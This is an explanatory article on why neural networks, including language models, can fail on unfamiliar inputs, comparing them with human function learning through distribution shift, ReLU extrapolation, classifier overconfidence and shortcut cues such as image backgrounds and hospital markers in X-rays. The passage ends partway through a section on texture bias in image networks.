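# How people and AI systems reason differently, and why AI systems can fail on unfamiliar inputs

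## Unfamiliar inputs and three meanings of "linear" reasoning

Most modern artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn from examples instead of following written rules for tasks such as telling a cat from a dog or continuing a sentence. A developer collects many examples, and a training procedure adjusts a mathematical function until its outputs match them. The system usually does well on new inputs that resemble those examples. It may do well or badly on other inputs, and it sometimes fails on cases that most people find easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment written for policymakers, describes the abilities of leading systems as "jagged": they excel at difficult tests but fail at some basic tasks, do worse in languages that are rare in their training data, and struggle with unfamiliar interfaces and unusual problems.

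People also fail on unfamiliar problems, and AI systems change from month to month. A comparison between the two therefore means little unless it specifies which AI system and which people were tested, and when.

### Fitting a network to examples

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable values, called weights. Its units, called neurons, are arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by weights, adds up the results and passes on a simple transformation of the sum. In an image network, early layers may learn to respond to edges, and later layers may learn to combine edges into patterns such as faces. The network learns these features during training, without engineers choosing them.

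Training works by correcting errors. The network takes an example $x$, say a photograph, and produces an output $f(x)$. A loss function $l$ measures how far that output lies from the right answer $y$, and an algorithm nudges the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. After many passes over $n$ examples, the procedure has pushed down the average loss:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} l(f(x_i), y_i)$$

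Ideally, the developer would minimise the expected loss over every case the system will meet, but nobody can collect all those cases. The *Environment and Distribution Shift* section of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* presents the average loss over the examples as a practical substitute for that expectation. How well the substitute works depends on how representative the examples are. Where there are no examples, the data do not directly constrain $f$, and its values there depend on the structure of the network and on how training happened to proceed.

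A language model is a network of this kind, and the right answers it trains on come from ordinary text. Developers split the text into tokens (words or parts of words) and train the network to predict each token from the ones before it. The network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. To generate text, software picks one token using these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the result. After this initial training, developers usually train the model further on sample answers, human ratings, or tasks whose results a program can check.

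A chain of thought is the intermediate text that a language model writes before its answer. Each token the model writes becomes part of its input, so it can use earlier results in later steps. A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained, usually by rewarding correct results, to write a long chain of thought before answering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground and stays dry until it drowns. A model without a chain of thought answered "sugar cube" and explained away sugar being white. A reasoning model checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues and favoured the coffee beans. This single example doesn't show how often a chain of thought helps.

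### Training distribution and distribution shift

The training distribution is the range of inputs, and their relative frequencies, from which a model's training examples came. In symbols it is $P_{train}(x,y)$, the probability of drawing input $x$ together with answer $y$. The cases that the model meets later have a distribution of their own, and a distribution shift is any difference between the two:

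$$P_{train}(x,y) \neq P_{test}(x,y)$$

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that the training distribution would produce rarely or never.

The joint distribution of inputs $x$ and answers $y$ can be factored in two ways, $P(x,y) = P(y|x)P(x) = P(x|y)P(y)$. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that estimates what students know, classifies shifts by which factor changes. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for each input stays the same. The textbook's example is a classifier that learned cats and dogs from photographs and then receives cartoons. Under label shift, the frequency of each answer changes, but the inputs that go with each answer look the same. Influenza causes much the same fever and cough in July as in January, but far fewer feverish patients have it in July, so a diagnostic system fitted to winter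 data will diagnose it too often. Under concept shift, the right answer for a given input changes. For example, the name for a soft drink varies across the United States, and *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, gives the case of a negative word that becomes slang for something good.

How much a developer can repair depends on the kind of shift. The standard correction for covariate shift gives each training example the weight $P_{test}(x)/P_{train}(x)$, so that cases more common in use than in training count for more. This works only if every test input had some chance of appearing in training. If $P_{train}(x)$ is zero, the weight is infinite, and reweighting old examples cannot help. Concept shift can be worse, because the inputs may not reveal it. If the labels "cat" and "dog" were swapped overnight, the incoming pictures would look exactly as they did before, so a developer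 could not detect the change from the pictures alone.

Shifts often come from how people collect the data. The textbook describes a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Healthy older men were hard to recruit, so the company took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet, but it would have been of little use on real patients.

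### What people and machines carry over to new cases

*Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) offers one explanation of why a person might cope with a shift that causes a network to fail. This perspective paper by 25 researchers in AI and cognitive science grew out of a seminar in May 2024. It was published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in September 2025, according to Bielefeld University's *humans and machines learn differently* (2025).

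The paper notes that "generalisation" can mean the process of turning examples into something general, the product of that process (a category, a rule or a fitted model), or the application of that product to new data. It argues that people and statistical learners already differ in the process. People tend to form sparse concepts and rules from a few instances, which they can combine and carry into other domains by analogy. For example, someone who understands "grandparent" as "parent of a parent" can apply it to a family of invented creatures with invented names. Statistical learners extract patterns and probability distributions from large amounts of data, and these tend to hold where the data are dense and fail on tasks too far from that data. The paper attributes much of the human advantage to prior knowledge, from evolution or experience, of how objects and other people behave, much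 of it knowledge of causes.

This is a synthesis of other people's findings and includes no new experiment comparing people with models. Its scorecard gives whole families of methods a plus or a minus, and statistical methods get a minus for learning from few samples, robustness to shifted data and compositionality, the ability to handle new combinations of known parts. These grades don't show degrees of ability or differences between models in the same family. Ilievski and colleagues acknowledge that language models can learn a task from a few examples in a prompt, that generalisation appears more strongly in reasoning models, and that people also overgeneralise, for instance when they stereotype. The contrast is probably best treated as a set of hypotheses about where to look for differences.

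### Three claims behind "AI reasons linearly"

A popular shorthand for the contrast is that AI reasons "linearly" while people adapt. The word covers three separate claims.

One meaning of "linear" concerns the shape of a function. In this sense, the network's output continues as a straight line beyond the region that the training examples cover. A network that takes one number and outputs one number can have this property or lack it. Researchers check by training a network on part of a curve and looking at its predictions outside that part, or by deriving the behaviour from the network's structure.

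In another sense, reasoning is "linear" when the model works through a problem in text, one step at a time, with each step building on those before. Scores on final answers cannot show whether a model reasons this way, because it might write out steps that have little to do with its answer. To find out, researchers have to delete or alter steps and see whether the answer changes.

The remaining claim concerns where the steps come from. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) hypothesizes that a chain of thought approximates reasoning paths from the training data and therefore breaks down as problems differ more from that data. Testing this requires knowing what the training data contained, so the study trained its own models from scratch in an artificial environment.

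None of the three claims implies another. A network that predicts house prices from floor area may well continue in a straight line past the largest house in its data, without writing any steps. A long-division program works step by step and gets the right answer for numbers nobody has divided before. A language model could give the remembered answer to a famous puzzle without any working, and give the same answer to an altered version. So a proof about straight-line extrapolation is not evidence about chains of thought, and writing one step after another does not show that a model can only repeat old solutions.

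### What is unfamiliar to a model trained on the web?

If a classifier learned from a fixed set of photographs, anyone who has the set can say what is missing from it. Leading language models learn from an immense number of examples from across the internet, and outsiders can rarely inspect those examples. The survey *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024) says that little research had dealt with out-of-distribution (OOD) detection for such models, mainly because it is hard to define what the training data left out.

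Familiarity is also a matter of degree. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes the training data of a general-purpose model as a mixture

$$P_{pre} = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \alpha_j P_j$$

in which each source $P_j$ has a share $\alpha_j$. A little-used language may be in the mixture with a tiny share, which makes it rare without making it absent. The same work adds that a test of a language model includes prompts, formats, scoring rules and judges. A familiar question in an odd format can therefore be a shifted input.

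Machine learning researchers ordinarily keep test items out of the training data. Talwar (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, considers an evaluator who can't be sure of this and sees only the model's outputs on the test set. He proves that accurate evaluation is then feasible only if the distribution comes close to having "small support", meaning that nearly all its probability falls on a limited number of distinct inputs. Intuitively, a model that has memorised the test answers looks the same as one that can do the task, unless the test covers almost every possible question.

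In practice, researchers estimate unfamiliarity indirectly. When the training text is public, or a large public collection can stand in for it, they count how often a phrase or type of problem occurs, though counts of exact wording miss paraphrases and translations. When no corpus is available, they commonly use perplexity, which is high when the model assigns a text low probability. Because perplexity comes from the model being tested, it is hardly an independent measure.

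Material that appeared after the training cutoff, the date at which data collection stopped, may also be unfamiliar to a model. Ilievski and colleagues cite a result by Li and Flanigan, who found that ChatGPT did surprisingly well on benchmarks published before its release and much worse on those published later. They take this as a sign that test material had leaked into training, which seems likely, though later benchmarks may also have been harder. A recent date does not guarantee unfamiliar content, since a new exam, for example, can reuse old questions.

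Researchers can also change the names, numbers, symbols or conventions of a known problem without changing the method that solves it, then compare scores on the original and this matched variant. They do not need access to the corpus, but they do need some assurance that the change has not made the problem harder. One way to get it is to test people on both versions.

The cleanest solution is to control the training data, as *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) does. It uses TinyStories, a collection of short stories generated by a language model and expected to be free of typing errors. A small model receives the text letter by letter, so that a misspelling cannot also change how words split into tokens. The paper then introduces one typo per word into a chosen percentage of the words. Typos are outside this model's training distribution, and the percentage sets the size of the shift. However,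 the model is tiny, and we would need separate evidence to know whether a finding about it carries over to a large web-trained model.

### Why "extrapolation" is a slippery word

One way to try to define an unfamiliar input is with geometry. An image is a list of numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. The convex hull of a set of points contains every weighted average of them (with weights that are not negative and sum to one). In the plane, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around pins placed at the points. A model is commonly said to interpolate when a new point falls inside the convex hull of its training data and to extrapolate when the point falls outside.

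Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that by this definition interpolation almost never happens with data of more than about 100 dimensions. They start from a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a ball in $d$ dimensions. As $d$ grows, the chance that a new point lies inside the hull of $N$ earlier ones approaches 1 if $N$ is above $2^{d/2}/d$ and 0 if it is below. As a rough guide, this threshold is about 11 trillion points for 100 dimensions and about $10^{459}$ for colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, which have 3,072 dimensions. CIFAR, a standard collection of such images, has 50,000 for training.

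Real images behave similarly. A network pretrained on the ImageNet photo collection computes 512 numbers for each picture, and the experiment used random selections of them. With 10 of these numbers, 90% of ImageNet test images fell inside the hull of the training images. With 20 it was 26%, and with 30 it was 1%. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had noted earlier that generalising from high-dimensional data requires extrapolation even when the data distribution has not shifted, and *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* had found most test images well outside the hull.

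Networks classify these test images well all the same. It follows that being outside the hull, by itself, does not predict failure.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts the geometric result but disputes what it implies about networks. He trained image classifiers, then used a second network to compress the 128 numbers in their last hidden layer. Eight numbers, or even four, were enough to preserve classification accuracy, and the vast majority of test images lay inside the hull in the compressed space. The two results are compatible because a hull depends on the coordinates used, and a curved remapping can move a point from outside to inside. Balestriero and colleagues had warned about this effect. Each corner of a high-dimensional cube lies outside the hull of the others, but the eight popular dimension-reduction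 methods they tested did not preserve this property. Bonnasse-Gahot's compression preserves accuracy, so it keeps what the classifier needs, though he tested only small networks on two simple image collections.

He also found that an input's closeness to the training examples is more closely related to accuracy than whether it lies inside the hull. This seems the more useful lesson. "Extrapolation", meaning prediction outside the region that the training examples cover, is a clear idea when the input is one or two numbers. For photographs and text, saying that a model failed because it had to extrapolate explains very little unless we also specify the space and how far the input is from the nearest examples.

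### Brittleness and lack of skill

A model is brittle if its performance drops sharply after a change that doesn't make the task harder. For example, a brittle model might solve 95% of a set of arithmetic puzzles but only 55% of the same puzzles when the names and quantities are swapped for others of equal difficulty. Models can also fail on unusual inputs for other reasons. A model that solves 20% of both versions is bad at arithmetic, and might only need more practice on ordinary puzzles. If the new quantities are much larger and people also slow down and make mistakes, part of the drop is due to the puzzles being harder.

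Ilievski and colleagues use the related term undergeneralisation for cases where a change in the input, perhaps one too small to notice, causes a considerable change in the model. They contrast it with overgeneralisation, a confident false prediction that ignores an important difference. Testing a model on a matched variant of a problem can expose either fault. The model may go wrong because a name has changed, or it may repeat the old answer when a changed number requires a new one. A score on only one version isn't enough to distinguish either fault from a lack of skill.

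## How neural networks and people extend a pattern beyond the data

When a network takes one number and returns one number, a graph can show its predictions as a curve that passes through or near the training examples, which are plotted as dots. In a common kind of network, the curve becomes a straight line on each side beyond the outermost dots. People often continue a curve with a straight line too, though they can also learn patterns such as waves.

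### Why the ends of the curve are straight

Many networks use rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU takes a number $t$ and outputs $\max(0,t)$. It is "on" when $t$ is positive and passes $t$ through unchanged, and it is "off" otherwise. Consider only those inputs for which the same units are on. Each layer then just multiplies by weights and adds constants, and a series of such steps amounts to one step of the same kind. So in each region $i$ where the on/off pattern stays the same, the network computes

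$$f(x) = W_i x + b_i$$

The graph of this is a straight line if $x$ is one number and a flat plane if $x$ is two. The whole function consists of flat pieces joined at their edges, so people call it piecewise linear.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that along any straight path out from the origin, a ReLU network eventually settles on one linear function. The network's units have a finite number of on/off patterns, so they divide the input space into a finite number of regions, each with its own linear function $W_i x + b_i$. The regions are convex, so a straight path cannot leave one and return to it later. The path must therefore eventually enter a region that it never leaves. From there the network keeps using the same $W_i$ and $b_i$, however far the input is from the nearest training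 example.

### A network that has seen five points of $x^2$

Suppose the training examples are the values of $x^2$ at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Writing $[t]_+$ for $\max(0,t)$, the following small network fits all five points exactly:

$$f(x) = x + 2[x-1]_+ + 2[x-2]_+ + 2[x-3]_+$$

The network connects the data points with lines of slope 1, 3, 5 and 7. Above $x = 3$, all three ReLUs are on, and the formula reduces to $7x - 12$.

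| Input $x$ | True value $x^2$ | Network's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 4 | −2 |
| 3.5 | 12.25 | 12.5 |
| 5 | 25 | 23 |
| 10 | 100 | 58 |
| 20 | 400 | 128 |

Beyond 4, the prediction is too low by $(x-3)(x-4)$, which is small at first and then grows roughly with the square of the distance from 4. The fit to the five examples gives no sign of this error.

Other ReLU networks also fit these five points but behave differently beyond them, such as one with a fourth unit that switches on at 5. Hanin (2021), in *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D*, gives a reason to expect the slope of 7. Among networks with one layer of ReLUs that fit every point exactly, those with the smallest sum of squared neuron weights all follow the line through the last two points from the second-to-last point onwards. Intuitively, a unit that switches on at 5 adds to the weights without improving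 the fit. Developers often penalise large weights during training, so small weights are plausible, but Hanin leaves open whether training arrives at such a network.

### What training does outside the data

The argument from regions shows only that a ReLU network *eventually* becomes linear, and its last bend could be far from the data. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) therefore examines how quickly a trained network becomes linear away from the data.

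Their Theorem 1 describes someone who walks away from the origin in a direction $v$. After reaching the point $x_0 = tv$, the walker goes a further distance $h$ and records how much the prediction changes. As $t \to \infty$,

$$f(x_0 + hv) - f(x_0) \to \beta_v h$$

where $\beta_v$ is a fixed slope that depends on the direction and the training data. The theorem also gives a rate: the measured slope is within $\epsilon$ of $\beta_v$ once $t$ is of order $1/\epsilon$.

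The proof covers two-layer ReLU networks trained with squared loss in the "neural tangent kernel" regime. In this idealisation, the network is infinitely wide, starts from random weights of a certain scale, and learns in infinitely small steps. Training then gives the same result as a well-understood statistical method, so researchers can calculate how the network extrapolates. Real networks are finite and usually deeper, so Xu and colleagues also trained networks of various depths and widths. When they fitted straight lines to the predictions outside the training range, the lines explained more than 99% of the variation every time. The predictions began to straighten almost immediately beyond the training data.

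These networks failed to continue quadratic, cosine and square-root functions but did well on linear ones. Theorem 2 guarantees that the same idealised network converges to the true function as the number of training examples grows, if that function is $\beta^\top x$ and the examples cover every direction from the origin. This condition is demanding, because it fails if even one input was always positive in training or never varied. The network may then continue wrongly even though the true function is linear. Xu and colleagues connect this to misleading correlations in real data. If a photo collection shows camels only in deserts, for example, the training examples leave out whole directions, such as camels on grass.

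### Measurements inside and outside the training range

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, measured how small trained networks approximate curves. They begin inside the data, where networks normally do well. A straight line joining two points of a curve misses the curve in between, by at most

$$\frac{h^2 \max|f''|}{8}$$

where $h$ is the gap between the points and $f''$ measures how sharply the curve bends. For $x^2$ with points one unit apart this is 0.25, the error at 3.5 in the table. A line placed to cut through the curve, instead of joining points on it, can halve the error. No line can do better, so the number of pieces sets a minimum error for a piecewise linear network.

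Training did not reach this minimum. In 24 runs with networks of eight widths, each network's largest error was 1.3 to 14.9 times the minimum possible for its number of pieces. In 23 runs, it was larger than the error from connecting the points with straight lines. These errors are small enough to go unnoticed in an average score, but they occur even on familiar inputs.

More data helps a network place its bends better. Rocha and colleagues trained networks with 12 hidden units on $x^2$ between −3 and 3, using 5, 10, 25 and then 150 points. Each unit can add at most one bend. The number of bends in use rose only from 10 to 12, while the error fell from 0.399 to 0.052, so most of the improvement came from better placement. However, extra points inside the same range would not make the network bend outside it.

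Many language models use smoother units than ReLU, such as GELU and the closely related SiLU. A single GELU unit becomes a straight line on one side and goes flat on the other, but Rocha and colleagues found that GELU networks usually grow in both directions. Of the 15 they trained, 14 did so, and the exception was a poor fit. Their 64-unit network for $x^2$ had 34 units facing one way and 30 facing the other, so it grew on both sides, with slopes of 5.50 and −5.93. At $x = 200$ it returned about 1,100 instead of 40,000. A network with sigmoid units, which level off on both sides, flattened out at around 20 and 23.

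The size of the error depends on how far the inputs are from the training range. Between −6 and 6, twice the training range, the GELU network stayed closer to the parabola than the ReLU and sigmoid networks did, because two lines sloping in opposite directions resemble a parabola for some distance.

### Growing confidence and average answers

A classifier outputs a probability for each category instead of an unrestricted number, so its predictions cannot grow without limit, but its confidence can still rise towards 100%.

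The network computes a score $f_k(x)$ for each category and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, $e^{f_k(x)} / \sum_r e^{f_r(x)}$. These probabilities depend on the gaps between the scores. In the outermost region of a ReLU network, each score follows a straight line, so scores with different slopes keep moving apart. If two scores rise by 2 and 1 for every unit of distance, the gap after 10 units is 10 and the softmax gives the leading category more than 99.99%. Hein and colleagues prove that confidence approaches 100% along almost every direction from the origin, provided that no two categories have identical weights in any region. They consider it hardly imaginable that a normally trained network would violate this condition.

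Hein and colleagues measured how much they had to multiply the pixel values of random-noise images before a classifier became 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The scaled images are not valid, because pixel values have a maximum, and the theorem does not directly apply to inputs with a limited range. But when they forced the scaled noise back into the permitted range, ordinary networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images.

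The theorem applies to ordinary ReLU networks, and a different design can avoid the problem. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra category that dominates the original ones far from the data.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found nearly the opposite behaviour in networks for images and text. As inputs became less familiar, the predictions tended to move towards one constant answer. It was close to the best answer that a network could give without looking at the input at all:

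$$f^*_{\text{constant}} = \arg\min_f \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i)$$

With squared loss, the constant answer is the average of the training answers, which is 6 for the five points of $x^2$. A network that behaved this way would move towards 6 at $x = 10$, while the joined-up lines give 58. For a classifier, the constant answer is the frequency of each category in training, for example 10% for each of ten equally common categories.

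The experiments covered eight datasets, with shifts such as photographs to sketches, added image corruptions, and changes in product reviews. Kang and colleagues measured how unfamiliar the new data were by training a small separate model to distinguish the new data from the training data. The more easily this model could do so, the closer the main network's predictions came to the constant. The pattern held for three loss functions, and for convolutional networks (a standard design for images) and transformers. Exceptions included inputs deliberately altered to fool a network, and Kang and colleagues say they cannot yet fully characterise when the pattern occurs.

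Their explanation is that a trained network's later layers respond mainly to features that familiar inputs produce. An unfamiliar input matches these features less well, so its signal shrinks as it passes through the network. The output then depends mostly on the constants that each layer adds, which together produce something close to the average answer. Measurements on two image collections agree with each step. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, found that networks learn this constant answer early in training, before they make use of the input, which may partly explain why they can fall back on it.

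### When each behaviour occurs

Hein and colleagues and Kang and colleagues moved away from the data in different ways, which probably explains much of the conflict between their results. Multiplying every pixel by a large number strengthens the signal inside the network. Rotating a digit or turning a photograph into a sketch keeps the pixels in their normal range, and the signal tends to weaken because the features no longer match those the network learned.

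Rocha and colleagues limit their claim about runaway lines to networks that output an unrestricted number and lack normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside a network. In a related explanation, they attribute the constant answers partly to normalisation, partly to high-dimensional inputs and partly to softmax, which keeps outputs bounded. Softmax cannot be enough by itself, since the overconfident classifiers that Hein and colleagues studied also use it.

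Real cases can fall between the extremes. The ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier in the Hein experiments had an average confidence of 95% on CIFAR-10 test images and 80% on pictures of house numbers, which belong to none of its categories. That drop still left its confidence far above the 10% that a full return to the average would give.

None of this translates directly into a prediction about a large language model. Such models are transformers, which alternate between attention layers that mix information from different tokens and small networks that process each token's result. Several assumptions behind the proofs break down:

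- The input is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Nobody can multiply a word by 1,000, so an unfamiliar text is usually a new arrangement of familiar tokens.
- Attention multiplies quantities that themselves depend on the input, so the network as a whole is not piecewise linear even if its other units are ReLUs.
- Normalisation layers rescale the signals, which limits how far from their usual range the inner networks have to operate.

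Rocha and colleagues argue that transformers inherit the geometric problem from the small networks inside them. They also accept that normalisation stops those networks from receiving inputs far outside their usual range, which weakens the argument considerably. Kang and colleagues did test a transformer, but it was DistilBERT, a small model that they trained to choose among fixed labels. A chatbot that writes open-ended answers has no single obvious "average answer" to return to. It can also write out $10 \times 10 = 100$, and we couldn't predict whether it will from the slope of the curve between 3 and 4.

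### How people extend a curve

Psychologists study the same problem under the name "function learning". In a typical experiment, a participant sees a bar, predicts the length of a second bar, and then sees the correct length. The experimenter chooses the function that links the two lengths. School algebra is harder to apply to bars than to numerals. Someone who saw 0, 1, 4, 9 and 16 would probably recognise the squares. Participants train on bars from the middle of the range, then make predictions for shorter and longer ones without feedback.

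In *Extrapolation: The Sine Qua Non for Abstraction in Function Learning*, DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997) trained students on a linear, exponential or quadratic function. The students could extrapolate in all three cases, but they were most accurate on the straight line and made systematic errors on the curves. A model that only associated training inputs with outputs could learn the examples but could not extrapolate as people did. The researchers got a better match by adding a rule under which the model recalls the nearest learned example and extends a straight line from it, using the slope between neighbouring examples. That rule also gives 58 at $x = 10$ when applied to the last two of our five points.

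*Population of Linear Experts* (Kalish, Lewandowsky and Kruschke, 2004) proposed that people break a complicated function into several straight lines and choose between them. A ReLU network also builds a function from straight pieces, but its pieces join up and give one answer for each input, whereas a person might hold two contradictory lines and use one or the other on different occasions. The theory therefore predicts that a person's repeated answers to the same input will form separate clusters instead of scattering around a single value, and three experiments supported this.

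A later experiment by Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky, *Iterated Learning* (2007), showed the preference for lines especially clearly. Each participant learned from the previous participant's answers, as in a game of telephone. Most chains of participants ended up at a rising straight line, including ones that started from a falling line, a U-shaped curve or random points.

In *A Rational Model of Function Learning*, Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2015) treat this preference as a starting assumption that evidence can override. Their statistical model initially gives the most weight to rising lines, less to falling lines, and the least to curves. It reproduces many earlier results, including which functions people find hard to learn, but this doesn't establish that people carry out the same calculation.

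People can also extend patterns more complex than straight lines. *Compositional Inductive Biases in Function Learning* (Schulz, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2017) studied patterns built by adding or multiplying straight lines, repeating waves and smooth irregular curves. A line plus a wave, for instance, can describe seasonal sales that rise from year to year. Participants saw part of a curve and chose between two continuations, one from a model that combined these parts and one from a flexible model that did not. They consistently preferred the combined pattern, and they found such patterns more predictable and easier to remember.

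The two kinds of experiment put different demands on people. People who learn from one bar at a time have to remember the examples, while people looking at a graph can see several repetitions of a wave at once. Choosing a good continuation is also easier than producing one. So the later results do not overturn the earlier ones, and people may extend patterns in straight lines partly because they can see so little of the pattern. A ReLU network trained on a graph with several waves would fit them all with short straight segments but still continue in a straight line beyond the data.

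### Does a learner need the exact rule?

Rocha and colleagues argue that a system generalises beyond its training distribution only if it uses a representation "structurally equivalent" to whatever generated the data. This is a much stronger claim than that ReLU networks extrapolate in straight lines. On this view, a fitted approximation works only where the data kept it close to the truth. They argue similarly about applying rules to people or objects that a system has never encountered, and use the idea to say when a model should abstain.

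The best evidence for the claim is that networks succeed in the cases where it implies they can. The function $|x|$ consists of two straight lines, so a ReLU network can represent it exactly. A network trained on an interval around zero extends the function beyond that interval with almost no error. Rocha and colleagues add that the data must also be enough to identify the right function. A ReLU network can represent a zigzag with 50 teeth, but data covering only three of them isn't enough to determine the other 47.

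Giving a network part of the rule also helps it with only that part. In another test, the target depended only on distance from a centre, as $1/r^2$. Networks that received the distance directly kept an error of about 0.05 at angles they had never seen, but their error at unseen distances was 4.88, twice that of ordinary networks. Xu and colleagues had found something similar with networks that process graphs. Such a network finds shortest paths much better on unfamiliar graphs if its design includes a step that takes a minimum, because the parts it has to learn are then nearly linear. For bodies moving under gravity, networks did better when their inputs already contained the inverse-distance calculation.

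However, a suitable representation is often not enough. Belcak and Wattenhofer (2022), in *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks*, tested networks with wave-shaped units on repeating signals. The networks consistently failed to continue the signals when they had to learn the frequency. In one test, a network with a single unit had to learn a signal produced by an identical unit. Although its starting frequency was within 30% of the correct one, it found the correct one in only a small minority of runs. Training usually settled on a nearby frequency. These results are compatible with the claim, which is about what a system needs rather than what is sufficient, but they contradict the more confident statement by Rocha and colleagues that success returns "the moment" the rule falls within what a network can represent.

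Belcak and Wattenhofer also found that recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, could extend repeating signals fairly well when each prediction was fed back in as input. The predictions gradually drifted in frequency, height or shape, so the networks evidently had not learned the rule exactly, but they were still useful for a while beyond the data.

Whether that refutes the claim depends on what "generalises" means. If it means giving exactly the right answer at any distance, the claim is close to true by definition, since only a function identical to the rule is exactly right everywhere. If it means being accurate enough over the range that someone cares about, the claim is too strong. The network in our example is 8% too low at $x = 5$, which might be fine for a rough estimate, and the GELU network followed the parabola tolerably well to twice its training range.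 Rocha and colleagues say that their criterion is not a theorem. They would count it as refuted if a system fitted to a rule that isn't piecewise linear stayed exactly right on shifts chosen to make the system fail. The students in the 1997 experiment did not meet that standard on the curved functions, although they too could extrapolate.

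## Shortcuts that work in training and fail elsewhere

A network could recognise a cow in a photograph by its outline, its hide or the grass around it. If these nearly always occur together in the training images, the network can score well using any of them. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. Grass is a shortcut because cows can also appear without it, such as on a beach.

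### Why training favours shortcuts

Suppose half of a network's training images show cows and half show camels. In 95% of them the background matches the animal, with cows on grass and camels on sand. The animal's outline gives the right answer only 90% of the time, because some animals are half hidden or face the camera. A developer then uses the network on new images, perhaps from zoos, in which the background matches only 10% of the time.

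| Rule the network follows | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on the new images |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 95% | 10% |
| Outline | 90% | 90% |

Training lowers the average error on the training images, so it favours the background rule. This rule does much worse than tossing a coin on the new images. A test on images held back from the original collection would not reveal the problem, because the background matches in 95% of those too.

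A network that uses both cues can still have this problem. If the two cues go wrong independently, they disagree on 14% of the training images, and the background is right on about two thirds of those. A classifier that has to name one animal therefore does best by always following the background. The outline can only change the classifier's confidence, which should be about 99% when the cues agree and 68% when they don't.

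In this example the background is the more accurate cue during training. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) found that networks can also rely on an easy cue when a better one is available. Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to find simple functions. The paper measures a cue's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary that best separates the classes. The boundary needs only one piece if one class has low values and the other has high values, but six if the classes alternate in seven bands.

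In one experiment, each example was a list of numbers. A single threshold on one of the numbers could separate the two classes with only 95% accuracy. Each of the other numbers separated them perfectly, but its range was divided into seven bands that alternated between the classes. The trained networks scored about 95% on new examples. Shuffling the simple number among the examples reduced accuracy to 50%, while shuffling all the banded numbers made no difference. The networks were able to learn the bands, since those trained without the simple number did so and reached 100%. With the simple number present, the networks scored 98% to almost 100% on their own training examples, more than that number allows, apparently because they had memorised many of the exceptions instead of learning the bands.

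The researchers also built images with a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them could reach 95.4% accuracy from the photograph alone.

These datasets have unusually clean and separate cues. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that such demonstrations used partly synthetic data because a "feature" is easier to define there. They define the term more generally and establish the bias for networks with one hidden layer. Shah and colleagues hypothesize that misleading cues in real data tend to be the simple ones, but their experiments do not test this.

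### A hospital as a shortcut

Medical images can contain incidental cues, much as photos of cows often contain grass. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained and tested convolutional networks on 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems. The networks often did worse on X-rays from hospitals that had not supplied their training data, and networks could also identify which hospital system an X-ray came from.

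Recognising which hospital an X-ray came from helps a network predict pneumonia if some hospitals see more of it. Suppose 30% of the X-rays from one hospital show pneumonia, compared with 1% from another, and each hospital supplies half the X-rays. Given one random patient with pneumonia and one without, a network that recognised only the hospital would rank the sick patient higher 78% of the time, counting a tie as half a success. Among patients from the same hospital, it would do no better than chance.

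It is hard to tell how much of a particular diagnosis came from a cue that identifies the hospital. The networks are also old, but the problem comes from how people collected the images, and a better network might recognise the hospital even more easily.

### Texture and shape

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) describes the best-known shortcut experiment. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues used software to redraw a photograph of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They made 1,280 of these images from 16 categories, including bears, bottles and trucks. All four networks tested had classified the source pictures correctly, so a wrong answer was unlikely to mean that a network had never learned to recognize the object.

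Participants saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a patch of visual noise, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions didn't favor shape or texture. Shape bias is the share of shape answers among the answers that matched either shape or texture. It was 95.9% for people. For the standard convolutional networks, it was 17.2% (VGG-16), 22.1% (ResNet-50), 31.2% (GoogLeNet) and 42.9% (AlexNet).

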